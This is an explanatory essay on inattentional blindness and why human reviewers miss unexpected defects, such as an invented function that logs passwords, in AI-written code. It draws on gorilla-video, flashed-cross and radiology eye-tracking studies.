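# How human reviewers miss unexpected defects in AI outputs while checking for something else

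## What counts as missing an unexpected defect

People who check a piece of work for one thing often overlook other faults in it, even ones in plain view. Psychologists have studied such misses for about half a century. The best-known form is inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something visible and unexpected because attention is on another task. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the term. In its most famous demonstration, many people counting basketball passes in a video fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. People now approve code and text written by AI systems, and they may miss defects in the same way.

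Here is an invented example. A company asks an AI system for a function that exports customer records in order of last name, and gets this:

```python
def export_customers(customers, out):
    for c in sorted(customers, key=by_last_name):
        log.info("exporting %s %s", c.email, c.password)
        out.write(c.as_csv_row())
```

A reviewer is asked only to confirm that an AI-written function sorts customers by last name. The second line does the sorting, and a test run produces a file in the right order. The reviewer approves the function without noticing that the third line writes every customer's password into a log, where anyone with access to the logs can read it.

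In this example, sort order is the assigned property, meaning what the reviewer was asked to check or is actually checking. The password line is an unexpected defect, meaning a violation of some other property, in the same material, that nobody told the reviewer to look for. While reading, the reviewer also has an attentional set, which is the features or categories a person is currently prepared to notice. The task largely determines this set, which here probably includes sorting calls, keys and names.

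An attentional set can be based on meaning as well as on colour or shape; otherwise the idea would be of little use for code and prose. In *Setting sights higher*, Most (2013) had people track moving characters on a screen. According to Zivony and Eimer (2022), people tracking digits noticed an unexpected "3" more often than an "E", while people tracking letters noticed the "E" more often. In *How Meaning Shapes Seeing*, people were also more likely to notice unexpected items that belonged to the semantic category they were attending to, even when those items looked nothing like the attended ones. This effect was larger for words than for pictures. If the same holds for code review, a reviewer who is thinking about order should be more likely to notice a wrong comparison than a leaked password, but tracking digits on a screen is very different from reading code.

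An observer's attentional set can also differ from the instructions. When observers are told to follow squares among diamonds, and all the squares are black and all the diamonds white, they tend to follow the colour if it is easier to tell apart than the shape. They then miss an unexpected white square, even though it is a square. Similarly, a reviewer told to check that code works may check only that the tests pass.

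### Where the miss happens

"The reviewer missed it" covers several different events. Before anyone hears about the password line, the reviewer's eyes have to rest on it long enough to read it, the reviewer has to recognise it as a defect, and the reviewer has to tell somebody. As probabilities:

P(report) = P(look) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(report, given recognition)

This is the chain rule of probability. It does not assume that the stages are independent, only that nobody recognises the defect without looking at it or reports it without recognising it. (A reviewer who complains that the log message is badly formatted, and never mentions the password, has not reported the defect.)

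Suppose that 200 reviewers at each of three companies check the export function. The numbers are invented.

| Company | Look at the line | Recognise the defect | Report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 200 (25%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 18% |
| B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 45 of 180 (25%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 18% |
| C | 180 of 200 (90%) | 144 of 180 (80%) | 36 of 144 (25%) | 18% |

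A manager who counts only the reports cannot tell these companies apart, even though they need different remedies. If company A got every reviewer to read the line, and nothing else changed, reports would rise from 36 to 144. The same change at B or C would raise them only to 40.

The closest measured equivalent comes from radiology. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules (small abnormal growths). In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked directly at the nodule (a search error). In about 25%, the clinician looked at it only briefly (a recognition error), and in the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but still did not report it (a decision error). According to *A review of eye tracking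 for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the threshold between recognition and decision errors was 600 milliseconds of gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

Those percentages are shares of the misses, so they cannot go straight into the formula. If clinicians had missed 20 nodules out of 100 (another invented figure), the misses would split into 6, 5 and 9. The stage probabilities would then be 94/100, 89/94 and 80/89, or roughly 94%, 95% and 90%, which multiply to 80%.

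Kundel's decision stage also fits the formula only loosely. A clinician who stares at a cancer and concludes that it is benign has made a decision error in Kundel's scheme, but has not recognised a defect in the sense used here. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* also points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single 600-millisecond cut-off may misclassify some errors. Finally, the clinicians were searching for the nodules, so the proportions may not hold for unexpected defects.

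Measuring the stages takes some care because people are bad at reporting where they looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on the 12 places where they thought their eyes had been. Their answers were no better than their guesses about where somebody else would have looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 32 people reviewing code, reports a related gap. Participants spent longer looking at code labeled as written by a large language model, though some of them described treating it like any other code. A reviewer's claim to have read the whole thing carefully is therefore weak evidence that their eyes reached line three.

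The border between recognising and reporting is even harder to observe. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, they added an unexpected red line off to one side. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% of participants said no. The researchers then told participants about the line and made them choose which side it had been on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose correctly, whereas guessing would give 50%.

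In a later experiment, some people saw no extra object but got the same question. Of these, 7.2% said yes, compared with 71% of those who were shown one. These two rates imply that the group was biased towards saying no, so some of the denials came from caution. But this result applies to the group and can't show which individuals saw something. The cross was also on screen for only a fifth of a second, and picking left or right above chance requires much less than realising that a line of code leaks passwords.

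Memory can fail at this stage too. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, separate failures of perception from later failures, such as forgetting what one saw or doubting it. A reviewer could easily read the log line, mean to come back to it, and forget it by the end of the file. According to the paper, these failures need different remedies, because training can shift an over-cautious threshold and rehearsal or a prompt can help someone remember, but neither does much for someone who never perceived the thing.

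### Other explanations for the same approval

Inattention explains why the reviewer approved the export function if they could have caught the password line but missed it because their attention was on the sort order. The reviewer could also have approved it for several other reasons.

The reviewer may lack the knowledge to recognize the defect. Someone can read the third line with full attention and see nothing wrong because they don't know who has access to the logs, or because they assume that `c.password` holds a scrambled version. Radiologists distinguish this kind of error from oversight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* estimates that 60–80% of radiological errors are perceptual, where the reader failed to pick out an abnormality that was visible in retrospect, and 20–40% are cognitive, where the reader found it but misjudged what it was or how much it mattered. Lack of knowledge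 is only one kind of cognitive error, and it was one of the smaller categories when Renfrew and co-authors sorted 182 problem cases from a teaching hospital in 1992. There is no reason to expect the same proportions in code review, because radiologists train for years to recognize abnormalities, while a programmer may have had no security training.

The reviewer may also not have read the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about the subject, collects complaints that AI-written code has no human author who can explain its purpose, and that working out the purpose is draining. One commenter calls reviewing 5,000 lines of it after the fact "miserable". These opinions suggest why a reviewer might skim, but they don't show how often it happens. It can also be hard to separate not reading from inattention. A reviewer who never scrolled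 to the log line could not have seen it. If all four lines were on screen and the reviewer looked straight at the word `sorted` and no further, they also failed to look at the log line, but the assignment may well have directed their eyes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice instead of checking for oneself. For example, the AI system may have attached a note saying that the function handles personal data safely, and the reviewer believed it without checking. Results on the assigned property can help distinguish this from inattention. A reviewer absorbed in the sort order should do well at catching a sorting error, while one who has left the checking to the machine, or who isn't reading, should tend to miss both the sorting error and the password. A study that records only whether reviewers caught the password lacks this evidence.

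A reviewer may also see the password line and say nothing, because security is another team's job or because the request mentioned only sorting. Radiologists debate a similar problem with incidental findings, which are findings outside the purpose of the scan. Wu and Wolfe note that the profession typically expects radiologists to report these, though many turn out to need no action and cause needless worry and treatment. Failing to report one can also lead to a malpractice suit. So a reviewer who says nothing may have noticed the defect and decided not to report it, and the only way to find out is to ask them afterwards.

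Change blindness is often mentioned alongside inattentional blindness, but the two are different. Change blindness is the failure to notice that something has changed between one view and the next, and it can happen even to people who know a change is coming and are looking for it. Inattentional blindness requires only an item that the person does not expect, with no change or earlier view. Software that marks altered lines in colour should therefore do a lot to reduce change blindness in code review. But if the sort line and the password line were both new, it would mark them in the same colour and leave the reviewer's attentional set unchanged.

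### When inattention is the right explanation

Researchers can attribute a miss to inattention only if three conditions hold. First, they must know the defect exists, usually because they planted it and sometimes because it was discovered later. Otherwise they can't count misses, since a review with no findings may have been a review of good code.

The researcher also has to know what the reviewer was attending to, and varying it is much better. If half the reviewers are randomly assigned to check the sort order and half to check the handling of personal data, any difference in how often they catch the password line must come from the assignment or from chance. Some code review experiments do roughly this with security instructions. Merely knowing what reviewers were assigned to check is weaker evidence, because they may be attending to something else, as the black squares illustrate.

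A full-attention control comes last. It tests whether people can detect the item at all when they have no competing task or are told to look for it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Garg and co-authors that shows why this control is needed. Neuroradiologists doing a routine read of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in 55.5 of the 60 patients on average, so most of the lesions were detectable. Without this comparison, the misses might have meant that the lesions were very faint. The comparison still does not establish inattentional blindness, because it does not show what the routine readers were attending to or whether they were as skilled as the two radiologists.

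The control should use people like the reviewers under study. If security specialists catch the password line and ordinary programmers do not, the difference may be due to knowledge rather than attention. The instruction "Check whether this code writes passwords to a log" directs attention, but reviewers also learn from it that passwords in logs are a fault, so it can make lack of knowledge look like inattention. "Report anything wrong" reveals less but controls attention less well.

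Hults and colleagues set a stricter standard for inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, the main task must be possible without detecting it, and researchers must measure noticing directly, by asking or by recording an unambiguous action. Tracking gaze is not enough, because people can look straight at an object and not report it. Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 medical articles on the subject and concluded that most of the studies did not clearly isolate inattentional blindness from other kinds of miss. The most common problem was using several "unexpected" objects, because a person who spots one starts looking for more. Using several objects also raises the chance that a reviewer notices at least one. If reviewers would notice each of two planted defects half the time, and independently, 75% of them would notice at least one.

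Ordinary code review will rarely pass that test. A competent reviewer knows that any file may contain something bad and reserves some attention for it, as radiologists do for incidental findings, which is strictly speaking divided attention. Hults and colleagues concede that the difference doesn't matter to the patient, and it doesn't matter to a customer whose password is in the log either. But it could matter a lot to someone trying to prevent the next miss. Tests of attention predict who will miss a second target in a search, whereas a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that standard measures of cognitive ability predict who notices a truly unexpected object. A company might therefore be able to hire reviewers who divide their attention well, but nobody has shown how to hire people who notice what they aren't expecting.

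## Laboratory experiments on unnoticed objects

Laboratory experiments come closest to meeting the strict standard for inattentional blindness, because researchers decide what people attend to and can make sure that nobody expects the extra object. Most experiments use one of two procedures. In the older one, people follow a moving scene while something unexpected crosses it. In the other, they see a simple display for a fraction of a second.

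### The flashed cross

Mack and Rock described the brief procedure in their book *Inattentional Blindness* (1998), and Nartker and colleagues adapted it for their red-line experiment. The participant's primary task is to judge the arms of a cross. On the fourth trial, called the critical trial, another object appears without warning, and the experimenter then asks whether the participant saw anything other than the cross.

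Two control trials follow the critical trial. On the divided-attention trial, participants still judge the cross but now suspect that something else may appear, because the experimenter has just asked about an extra object. On the full-attention trial, they ignore the cross and only look for the extra object. Mack and Rock measured inattentional blindness as the noticing rate on the full-attention trial minus the rate on the critical trial. If 95% of people notice a shape when they are looking for it and 60% notice it on the critical trial, inattention accounts for 35 percentage points of the misses. The other 5 points are people who miss the shape even when looking for it.

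*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) summarises Mack and Rock's findings. When people attended to a cross at the centre of their gaze and an unexpected object appeared a little to one side, about 25% missed the object. When the cross was off to one side and the object appeared exactly where they were looking, about 75% missed it. The object's colour, tilt or movement did not make people more likely to notice it, although many psychologists had thought people register these features without attention. The object's meaning sometimes helped. People usually noticed their own name or a smiley face, but they tended to miss the name if Mack and Rock changed one letter.

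### Counting passes

Ulric Neisser and his colleagues began using moving scenes in these experiments in the 1970s. Neisser and Becklen (1975) showed 24 people two films in the same part of the screen, one of a hand-slapping game and one of a ball game, and asked them to follow only one. When the hand-slappers stopped and shook hands, one person mentioned it unprompted and three more mentioned it when questioned. Half of the participants showed no sign of having seen any of the four odd events in the films. In a later experiment, people watched two basketball teams and pressed a key for each pass by a specified team. A woman with an open umbrella strolled across the court for about four seconds, and only 6 of 28 people reported her. In the full-attention control, where people watched the film without a task, everyone noticed her.

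Many psychologists suspected, though, that people missed so much because the overlaid films looked ghostly. To test this, Simons and Chabris made 75-second videos of three players in white and three in black passing basketballs. After about 45 seconds, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the players. Half of the videos were transparent overlays like Neisser's, and the other half showed everyone in a single ordinary shot. Each viewer counted one team's passes, keeping either a single total (the easy task) or separate totals for bounced and thrown passes (the hard task).

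Immediately afterwards, viewers wrote down their counts and answered up to four questions, which ran from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. Simons and Chabris tested 228 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and dropped 36, mostly because they already knew about the effect or had lost count. That left 192, or 12 for each of the 16 combinations. These are the percentages who noticed the visitor:

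| Video and visitor | White team, easy | Black team, easy | White team, hard | Black team, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay, umbrella | 58 | 92 | 33 | 42 |
| Overlay, gorilla | 8 | 67 | 8 | 25 |
| Single shot, umbrella | 100 | 58 | 83 | 58 |
| Single shot, gorilla | 42 | 83 | 50 | 58 |

The transparency of the overlaid videos partly explains why viewers missed the gorilla or umbrella. Across all conditions, 42% of viewers noticed it in those videos, compared with 67% in the single-shot videos. A third of viewers therefore missed it even in ordinary footage, where it appeared in the middle of the scene.

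People noticed the gorilla, which was black, more often when they counted the black team's passes (58%) than when they counted the white team's (27%). The umbrella woman wore pale colours that matched neither team, and people noticed her at similar rates whichever team they watched (62% and 69%). People also noticed the gorilla or the woman more often during the easy count (64%) than during the hard one (45%). Most of that gap came from the overlays, where noticing fell from 56% to 27%. In the single-shot videos it fell only from 71% to 62%, which could easily be chance.

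The share of people who noticed the gorilla ranged from 8% to 83% across conditions, so "half of people miss the gorilla" is a loose summary. Each condition also had very few participants. Five of the 12 people who did the easy count of the white team in the single-shot video saw the gorilla, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 68%. The comparisons between teams and between tasks include more people and are more reliable.

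People who noticed the visitor miscounted only slightly more than those who missed it. The correlation between miscounting and noticing averaged 0.15.

### What raises and lowers noticing

Of the factors that might affect whether people notice an unexpected object, its similarity to the items they are attending to has the best support. The gorilla video is a crude test of this, so Most and colleagues (2001) replaced the players with black and white shapes drifting around a computer window. People counted how often the shapes of one colour bounced off the edges. As Hults and colleagues describe the results, people following the black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while people following the white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. Because the advantage switched with the task, neither grey can have been simply easier to see. About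 30% of people missed a red cross among the black and white shapes, even though it stood out from everything else.

Nartker and colleagues later ran a similar task with 1,278 people, of whom 29% missed the extra shape when it was the colour they were following and 87% missed it when it was the colour they were ignoring. Neisser mentioned a study in which the colour of the umbrella woman's shirt made little difference, but he never published the details, and several other laboratories have since found that similarity affects noticing. *What you see is what you set* (Most et al., 2005) concluded that a person's attentional goals influence noticing more than the object's properties do.

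These experiments don't separate the effect of attending to one colour from the effect of ignoring the other, and the difference matters for code review. If there are only two colours on the screen, an object that resembles the attended one necessarily differs from the ignored one. People may notice the black gorilla because they are looking for black, or miss it because they are suppressing black. Simons and Chabris thought that suppression might be important, since a viewer who has to disregard one team might end up disregarding everything except the team they are counting. A reviewer checking sort order has no second team to ignore, so if suppression causes many of the misses, the laboratory rates probably exaggerate how often such a reviewer would miss something.

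According to *The role of perceptual and cognitive load on inattentional blindness* (Matias, Belletier and colleagues, 2022), the usual explanation for the effect of difficulty is that the primary task has already taken up the attention needed to notice the unexpected object. Perceptual load is the amount of visual sorting a task demands, and cognitive load is the amount a person has to hold or work out in their head. Cartwright-Finch and Lavie (2007) studied perceptual load with a search task, in which people look for a target among other items, and found that more people missed the unexpected object when the load was higher. Fougnie and Marois (2007) varied cognitive load and found that participants missed more when they rearranged verbal items in memory than when they only kept them there. Simons and Jensen (2009), in *The effects of individual differences and task difficulty on inattentional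 blindness*, also found that people noticed less when the task was harder.

The direction of the load effect is well replicated, but its size is less well established, as the small drop in the single-shot gorilla videos suggests. Researchers have tested the effect often. *A tale of two theories* (2022), a meta-analysis of attentional set and load, drew on 317 effect sizes from 81 studies.

The effect of an object's position is less straightforward. Mack and Rock, among others, found that with flashed displays, people notice more objects inside the area they are attending to than outside it. But in the videos, the gorilla and the umbrella woman repeatedly crossed the path of the ball or of a player handling it, and people following the ball still missed them. Simons and Chabris inferred that people attend to objects and events rather than to places. However, they never compared a figure near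 the ball with one far from it, so their result shows only that people can miss a figure even when it is near the ball.

There is little evidence that people notice an unexpected object more often when it stays visible longer. Simons and Chabris made an extra video in which the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and was on screen for nine seconds. Half of the 12 viewers noticed it, against 42% for the ordinary five-second gorilla. In a study by Stoffregen and colleagues (1993), a woman with an umbrella was visible for 12 seconds and only 3 of 20 people reported her, although the camera was further away and she looked smaller. Wood and Simons (2019) report in *Now or never* that people who notice an object in this kind of task do so early. Some minimum time must still be needed, since only 7% of viewers reported the umbrella woman when Becklen and Cervone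 (1983) stopped the film with her halfway across.

Expectation has a large effect. In the standard procedure, people who miss an object on the critical trial typically detect it once they know that something might appear. Neisser and Becklen also found that participants who noticed one odd event were more likely to notice later ones. But this alertness can be narrow. In 2010, Daniel Simons made a sequel to the gorilla video for viewers who knew to expect the gorilla. He reports in *But did you see the gorilla* that they were so intent on the gorilla that they missed other unexpected events. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned to look for leaked passwords may be no better at noticing a deleted permission check.

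Practice at the primary task may also help people notice unexpected objects. After two practice trials, 48% of people noticed the woman with the umbrella in Neisser's video, compared with 21% of those without practice. Practice presumably makes the task easier, so this could be another example of the load effect.

### Perception, memory or report

Psychologists disagree about why people fail to report the gorilla. Mack and Rock, and later Simons and Chabris, held that people do not consciously perceive an object without attending to it. Jeremy Wolfe proposed in 1999 that people see the object but immediately forget it, which he called inattentional amnesia. A third possibility is that they have some idea that an object was there but are unwilling to say so.

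Simons and Chabris argued against the amnesia explanation, which holds that people see the unexpected object and then forget it. Their best evidence comes from the umbrella films. If people forget the woman after seeing her, more of them should report her when asked sooner. Becklen and Cervone found that 33% reported her when the film stopped right after she left, and 35% when it ran to the end. Neisser and Rooney stopped the film while she was still on screen and immediately had people choose between a picture of her and a picture of a boy with a soda can. After a correction for guessing, only 30% had noticed her. Simons and Chabris also noted that people who missed the gorilla were astonished when they saw the replay, and some refused to believe it had been there. This is weaker evidence, because people who had completely forgotten the gorilla would be astonished too.

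They conceded that the dispute may never end, since anyone who favors the amnesia explanation can always reply that people were asked too late. For getting defects reported, a memory that disappears within a second is about as useless as not perceiving the defect at all.

Unwillingness to report is easier to test. In the gorilla experiment, only one person who said no to the first question changed their answer as the questions became more specific, and Simons and Chabris took this as a sign that the others had seen nothing. Nartker and colleagues counter that all four questions invited a yes or a no, and that a person who has just denied seeing anything may not want to take it back. People may also doubt what they saw, or worry that admitting it will make them look like they neglected the counting.

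The flashed red line that many people could locate after denying that they had noticed it was the first of five experiments that Nartker and colleagues published in 2025, with about 25,000 participants in all. To separate caution from poor sight, they used signal detection theory, which takes two proportions as input. The hit rate, H, is the share of people who say yes when there was an extra object, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share who say yes when there wasn't. A function z converts each proportion into a distance on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then:

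sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A sensitivity of 0 means that people cannot tell the two situations apart. A positive bias means that they lean towards no.

In the largest experiment, the hit rate (H) was 0.71 and the false-alarm rate (F) was about 0.07, which gives a sensitivity of 2.0 and a bias of 0.45. If the model is right, people with the same sensitivity and no bias would have said yes in 84% of cases when the object was there and 16% when it was not.

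The later experiments also asked about other features and used longer displays. When the line could be red or blue, 58.5% of the people who denied seeing it named the right colour. In the largest experiment, people counted the bounces of white squares while an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Those who denied noticing the shape did better than chance on its colour (d′ = 0.12) and on whether it was a circle or a triangle (d′ = 0.23), but not on which side it had been on. These effects are very small. If people had no bias towards either answer, they correspond to about 52% and 55% correct, compared with 50% by chance.

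*eLife* judged the evidence in the paper by Nartker and colleagues convincing, but the reviewers' comments published with it include some substantial objections. One reviewer accepted the results but argued that they changed little. Of the 107 people who denied seeing the red line, 68 chose the correct side and 39 the wrong one. If 39 people guessed wrongly, about 39 others presumably guessed correctly by luck, which leaves 29 who had some information about the line. Counting those 29 as having noticed it lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. Using the same method, the reviewer estimated that the other experiments overstated the rate by between about 1 and 8 percentage points.

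Nartker and colleagues rejected this calculation because it assumes that a person either saw the line or did not. They think awareness comes in degrees and that inattention reduces it without eliminating it. They may well be right, but a company deciding whether to trust the people who check its AI outputs still needs to know how many of them will report a defect, and the reviewer's figures come closer to answering that.

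The same reviewer doubted the most striking result, that 204 people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing still located the line better than chance as a group. Eighteen of them also said they were highly confident about which side the line had been on, which suggests that they had misread a question. Fourteen of those 18 were right, and the reviewer expected the effect to vanish if these 18 were excluded. A rough calculation from the published sensitivity suggests that about 58% of the remaining 186 would still have been correct, so the effect would shrink but probably not disappear.

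The reviewer also objected that the experiments had no full-attention trial, in which participants look for the line. Nartker and colleagues had left it out because researchers often use it to exclude people, and excluding them can hide real cases of inattentional blindness. The reviewer pointed out in reply that researchers can run the trial without excluding anybody. Without it, nobody knows how many online participants would have missed the line even while looking for it.

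Another reviewer listed 18 earlier papers that had asked more than a single yes-or-no question, including the gorilla study, and accused Nartker and colleagues of misrepresenting the field. This reviewer also asked whether correct guesses prove awareness, since people can sometimes guess correctly about things they never consciously saw. Nartker and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and call their own interpretation tentative. Older evidence does not settle the question. Nobre, de Melo and colleagues reviewed studies of whether people process objects they fail to notice in *Implicit Processing During Inattentional Blindness*, but a later analysis by some of the same researchers found that the effect disappeared after they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

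The most plausible reading of these results is that some people miss the object altogether, some get a faint impression of it, and some see it well enough to answer a question about it but not to mention it unprompted. The faint impressions are probably of little use to a reviewer.

### Who notices

In *Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024), a meta-analysis of 38 articles, Simons, Hults and Ding found little evidence that attentive or intelligent people miss fewer unexpected objects, or that personality predicts noticing. They could extract usable results from 31 of the articles, which covered 74 separate samples and compared noticing with 14 measures of cognitive ability and 19 of personality.

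The 2015 study *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* gave people a flashed-cross task and a moving-shapes task, along with tests of how well they ignored known distractions and how quickly they switched between the parts of a picture and the whole. Together, the two tests explained about 2% of the variation in whether people noticed the unexpected object on the cross task and 1% on the moving-shapes task. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

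Several studies, including the one by Simons and Jensen, have found little connection between how well people track and whether they notice the object. This is surprising, because making the tracking task harder lowers noticing, so people who find tracking hard ought to notice less.

But measurement could hide a real relationship, because each person gives a single yes or no, which is a very noisy measure of how observant they are in general. The strongest correlation a study can expect to find is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the ability test has a reliability of 0.8, the single critical trial has a reliability of 0.13, and the true correlation is 0.5, the study would find a correlation of only about 0.16, which a small sample would easily miss. The meta-analysis acknowledges that most of its samples were small.

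In *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities or personality*, Frischkorn (2024) recommended a plan by Simons and three colleagues for a much larger test that would give each participant three different inattentional blindness tasks. The evidence so far rules out a strong and easily measured link between ability and noticing, but it does not show that everyone is equally likely to miss things.

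### From the screen to the review

Researchers get only one critical trial per participant, because anyone who has been asked about the extra object will look out for another one. They cannot test the same person repeatedly and average the results, so they can compare groups but can hardly say whether a particular person is careless. Someone who reviews code every day differs from these participants because each defect they find or hear about changes what they expect from the next file.

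The displays are also short. Even the gorilla is visible for only five or nine seconds, while a reviewer can reread a line of code. The chest-thumping gorilla gives some reason to doubt that extra time solves the problem, but no one in these experiments could pause the video or go back. People also miss longer events outside the laboratory. Chabris and colleagues (2011) had participants run behind an experimenter and count how often he touched his head. Many did not notice a staged fight near the path, which was visible for about 15 seconds.

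Finally, the password line is part of the code the reviewer is reading, whereas the gorilla has nothing to do with counting passes. This should make the line easier to notice than the gorilla, but the line may also stand out less because it looks like ordinary code.

A few simulations have used objects that matter to the job. Haines (1989) had pilots land in a flight simulator with flight information projected onto the windshield, and some failed to notice another plane blocking the runway. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which a gun lay in plain view on the dashboard. About 58% of police trainees and 33% of experienced officers missed it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but years of looking for weapons could have made a gun less unexpected to the officers, even if that experience didn't make them more likely to notice a gorilla.

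## Experiments on experts searching images

Radiologists are useful subjects for testing whether experience makes people more observant or only changes what they expect. They search cluttered images for small abnormalities, often with one question in mind.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe had 24 radiologists search chest CT scans for lung nodules. Radiologists read a CT scan by scrolling through a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body. Participants had roughly three minutes for each of five scans, which contained about ten nodules each. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five of the last scan's 239 slices. According to Hults and colleagues, the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) missed it.

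Drew, Võ and Wolfe also tracked the radiologists' eyes. More than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it, so a rule that made them look at more of the scan would not have helped them much.

The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla. The radiologists did only slightly better. Four of them noticed it, but if training made no difference, all four people who noticed would still have been radiologists about 5% of the time. The untrained people were also learning an unfamiliar task, which probably took up more of their attention. They may have missed the gorilla for that reason, rather than because they lacked a radiologist's expertise.

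A much larger study found no benefit from experience. According to Hults and colleagues, de Cassai and co-authors had 699 anesthesiologists and residents (doctors still in specialist training) work through five simulated surgical cases in an online survey. The chest X-ray in the last case had a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Asked to comment on that case, 34 people (4.9%) mentioned an animal or something abnormal in the shadow. Residents did so at a rate of 7.2% and anesthesiologists at 4.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for comments is a weak test of noticing, though, because someone who saw an odd shape may not have thought it worth mentioning.

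### Findings that matter to the patient

Radiologists might be better at noticing something unexpected if it were an abnormality they would need to report rather than a gorilla. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a scan from a real patient. Fifty radiologists, half of them residents, were instructed to click on every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. The instructions mentioned only nodules. The last scan contained 11 nodules, and also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

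Afterwards, the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the last case had seemed different and ending with the two specific findings. Thirty-three of the 50 (66%) said there had been no sign of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said the same of swollen lymph nodes. The true miss rates may be slightly higher. Three of the 17 people who said yes to breast cancer had answered no to at least one of the more general questions, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the direct question may have prompted a few of the yes answers.

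To check that the abnormalities were easy to see, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists over the internet. They ticked what they saw on a list that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes, and nobody ticked either for the normal scan. This is strong evidence that most of the first group could have found the mass if they had been looking for it. But because the list named the mass, we can't infer how many would have found it in an open-ended review, where the instruction is to report anything wrong. The second group also saw two scans instead of seven, on their own screens.

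Experience made no clear difference to whether radiologists noticed the mass. Those who reported it had finished medical school 12.8 years earlier on average, and those who missed it 12.1 years earlier. The two groups found 60% and 58% of the nodules, respectively. Williams and colleagues conclude that expertise does not protect against inattentional blindness, but their evidence is too weak to establish that. The data are compatible with the radiologists who noticed the mass having had anywhere from seven years less experience than the others to eight years more. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit "no difference" than "some difference", was 3.35, and Williams and colleagues treat anything above 3 as moderate evidence. Those who noticed the mass also read more chest scans in a typical week (55 against 33), but the test of that difference was inconclusive. Comparing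 radiologists with one another also can't show whether radiologists as a group do better than other people.

The eye movements suggest that radiologists missed the mass in a different way from the gorilla. Those who reported the mass looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, while those who missed it looked for about half a second. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where there are no lung nodules, and the lymph nodes lay inside it. Williams and colleagues suspect that radiologists pay less attention to areas beyond the organ they are examining. That would explain why more than twice as many reported the lymph nodes as reported the mass, even though the mass was huge. But the difference in looking time was not conclusive either, and some of it must be a result of noticing the mass, since a radiologist who notices a tumour will keep looking at it.

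Hults and colleagues told 18 participants that the patients in a set of abdominal scans were liver donors and told 19 that they were kidney donors, then asked everyone to report any concerning regions. Participants searched the organ they had been primed to think about more thoroughly, but there was no significant difference in how many abnormalities they found in the two organs. Overall, they found 44% of the abnormalities. One possible reason is that "report any concerning regions" is a much broader assignment than "mark all nodules", and a remark about donors may do little to narrow it. If so, a reviewer told to check only how a function sorts customers may be more likely to miss a password in its code than one who is just told that the function sorts customers.

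The result for ophthalmologists is more dramatic but harder to interpret. Hults and colleagues cite a study by Zamir in which 12 ophthalmologists were asked to look for malignant melanoma, a cancer, and rule it out. Eleven missed signs of iron toxicity from a metallic object. With only 12 people, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. The count also doesn't show whether the 11 overlooked the signs or saw and misread them. Showing the same case to other ophthalmologists without mentioning melanoma would help settle this.

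Radiologists learn to look out for incidental findings, so a breast mass is never unexpected in the way a gorilla is. Williams and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found incidental findings on about a quarter of diagnostic images. Two-thirds of the radiologists therefore missed the mass even though finding it would ordinarily be part of their job. But they knew that no patient depended on them, and after several scans with nothing but nodules to find, they may have come to treat the task as only looking for nodules.

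Hults and colleagues also mention a study of CT scans from patients with an extra rib, in which only about 25% of the initial reports noted the rib. Some of those radiologists probably saw it but decided it wasn't worth reporting.

### Whether expertise helps

The best-known evidence that expertise helps comes from basketball. In *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness*, Memmert (2006) showed the gorilla video to 24 basketball players and 24 people without basketball experience. Fifteen of the players noticed the gorilla, compared with eight of the novices. The evidence is borderline, because if the two groups were equally observant, a gap this large would still occur by chance between 4% and 8% of the time, depending on the statistical test. In another experiment, Memmert tracked the eyes of children watching the video. Those who missed the gorilla had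 looked at it for about a second, as long as those who noticed it.

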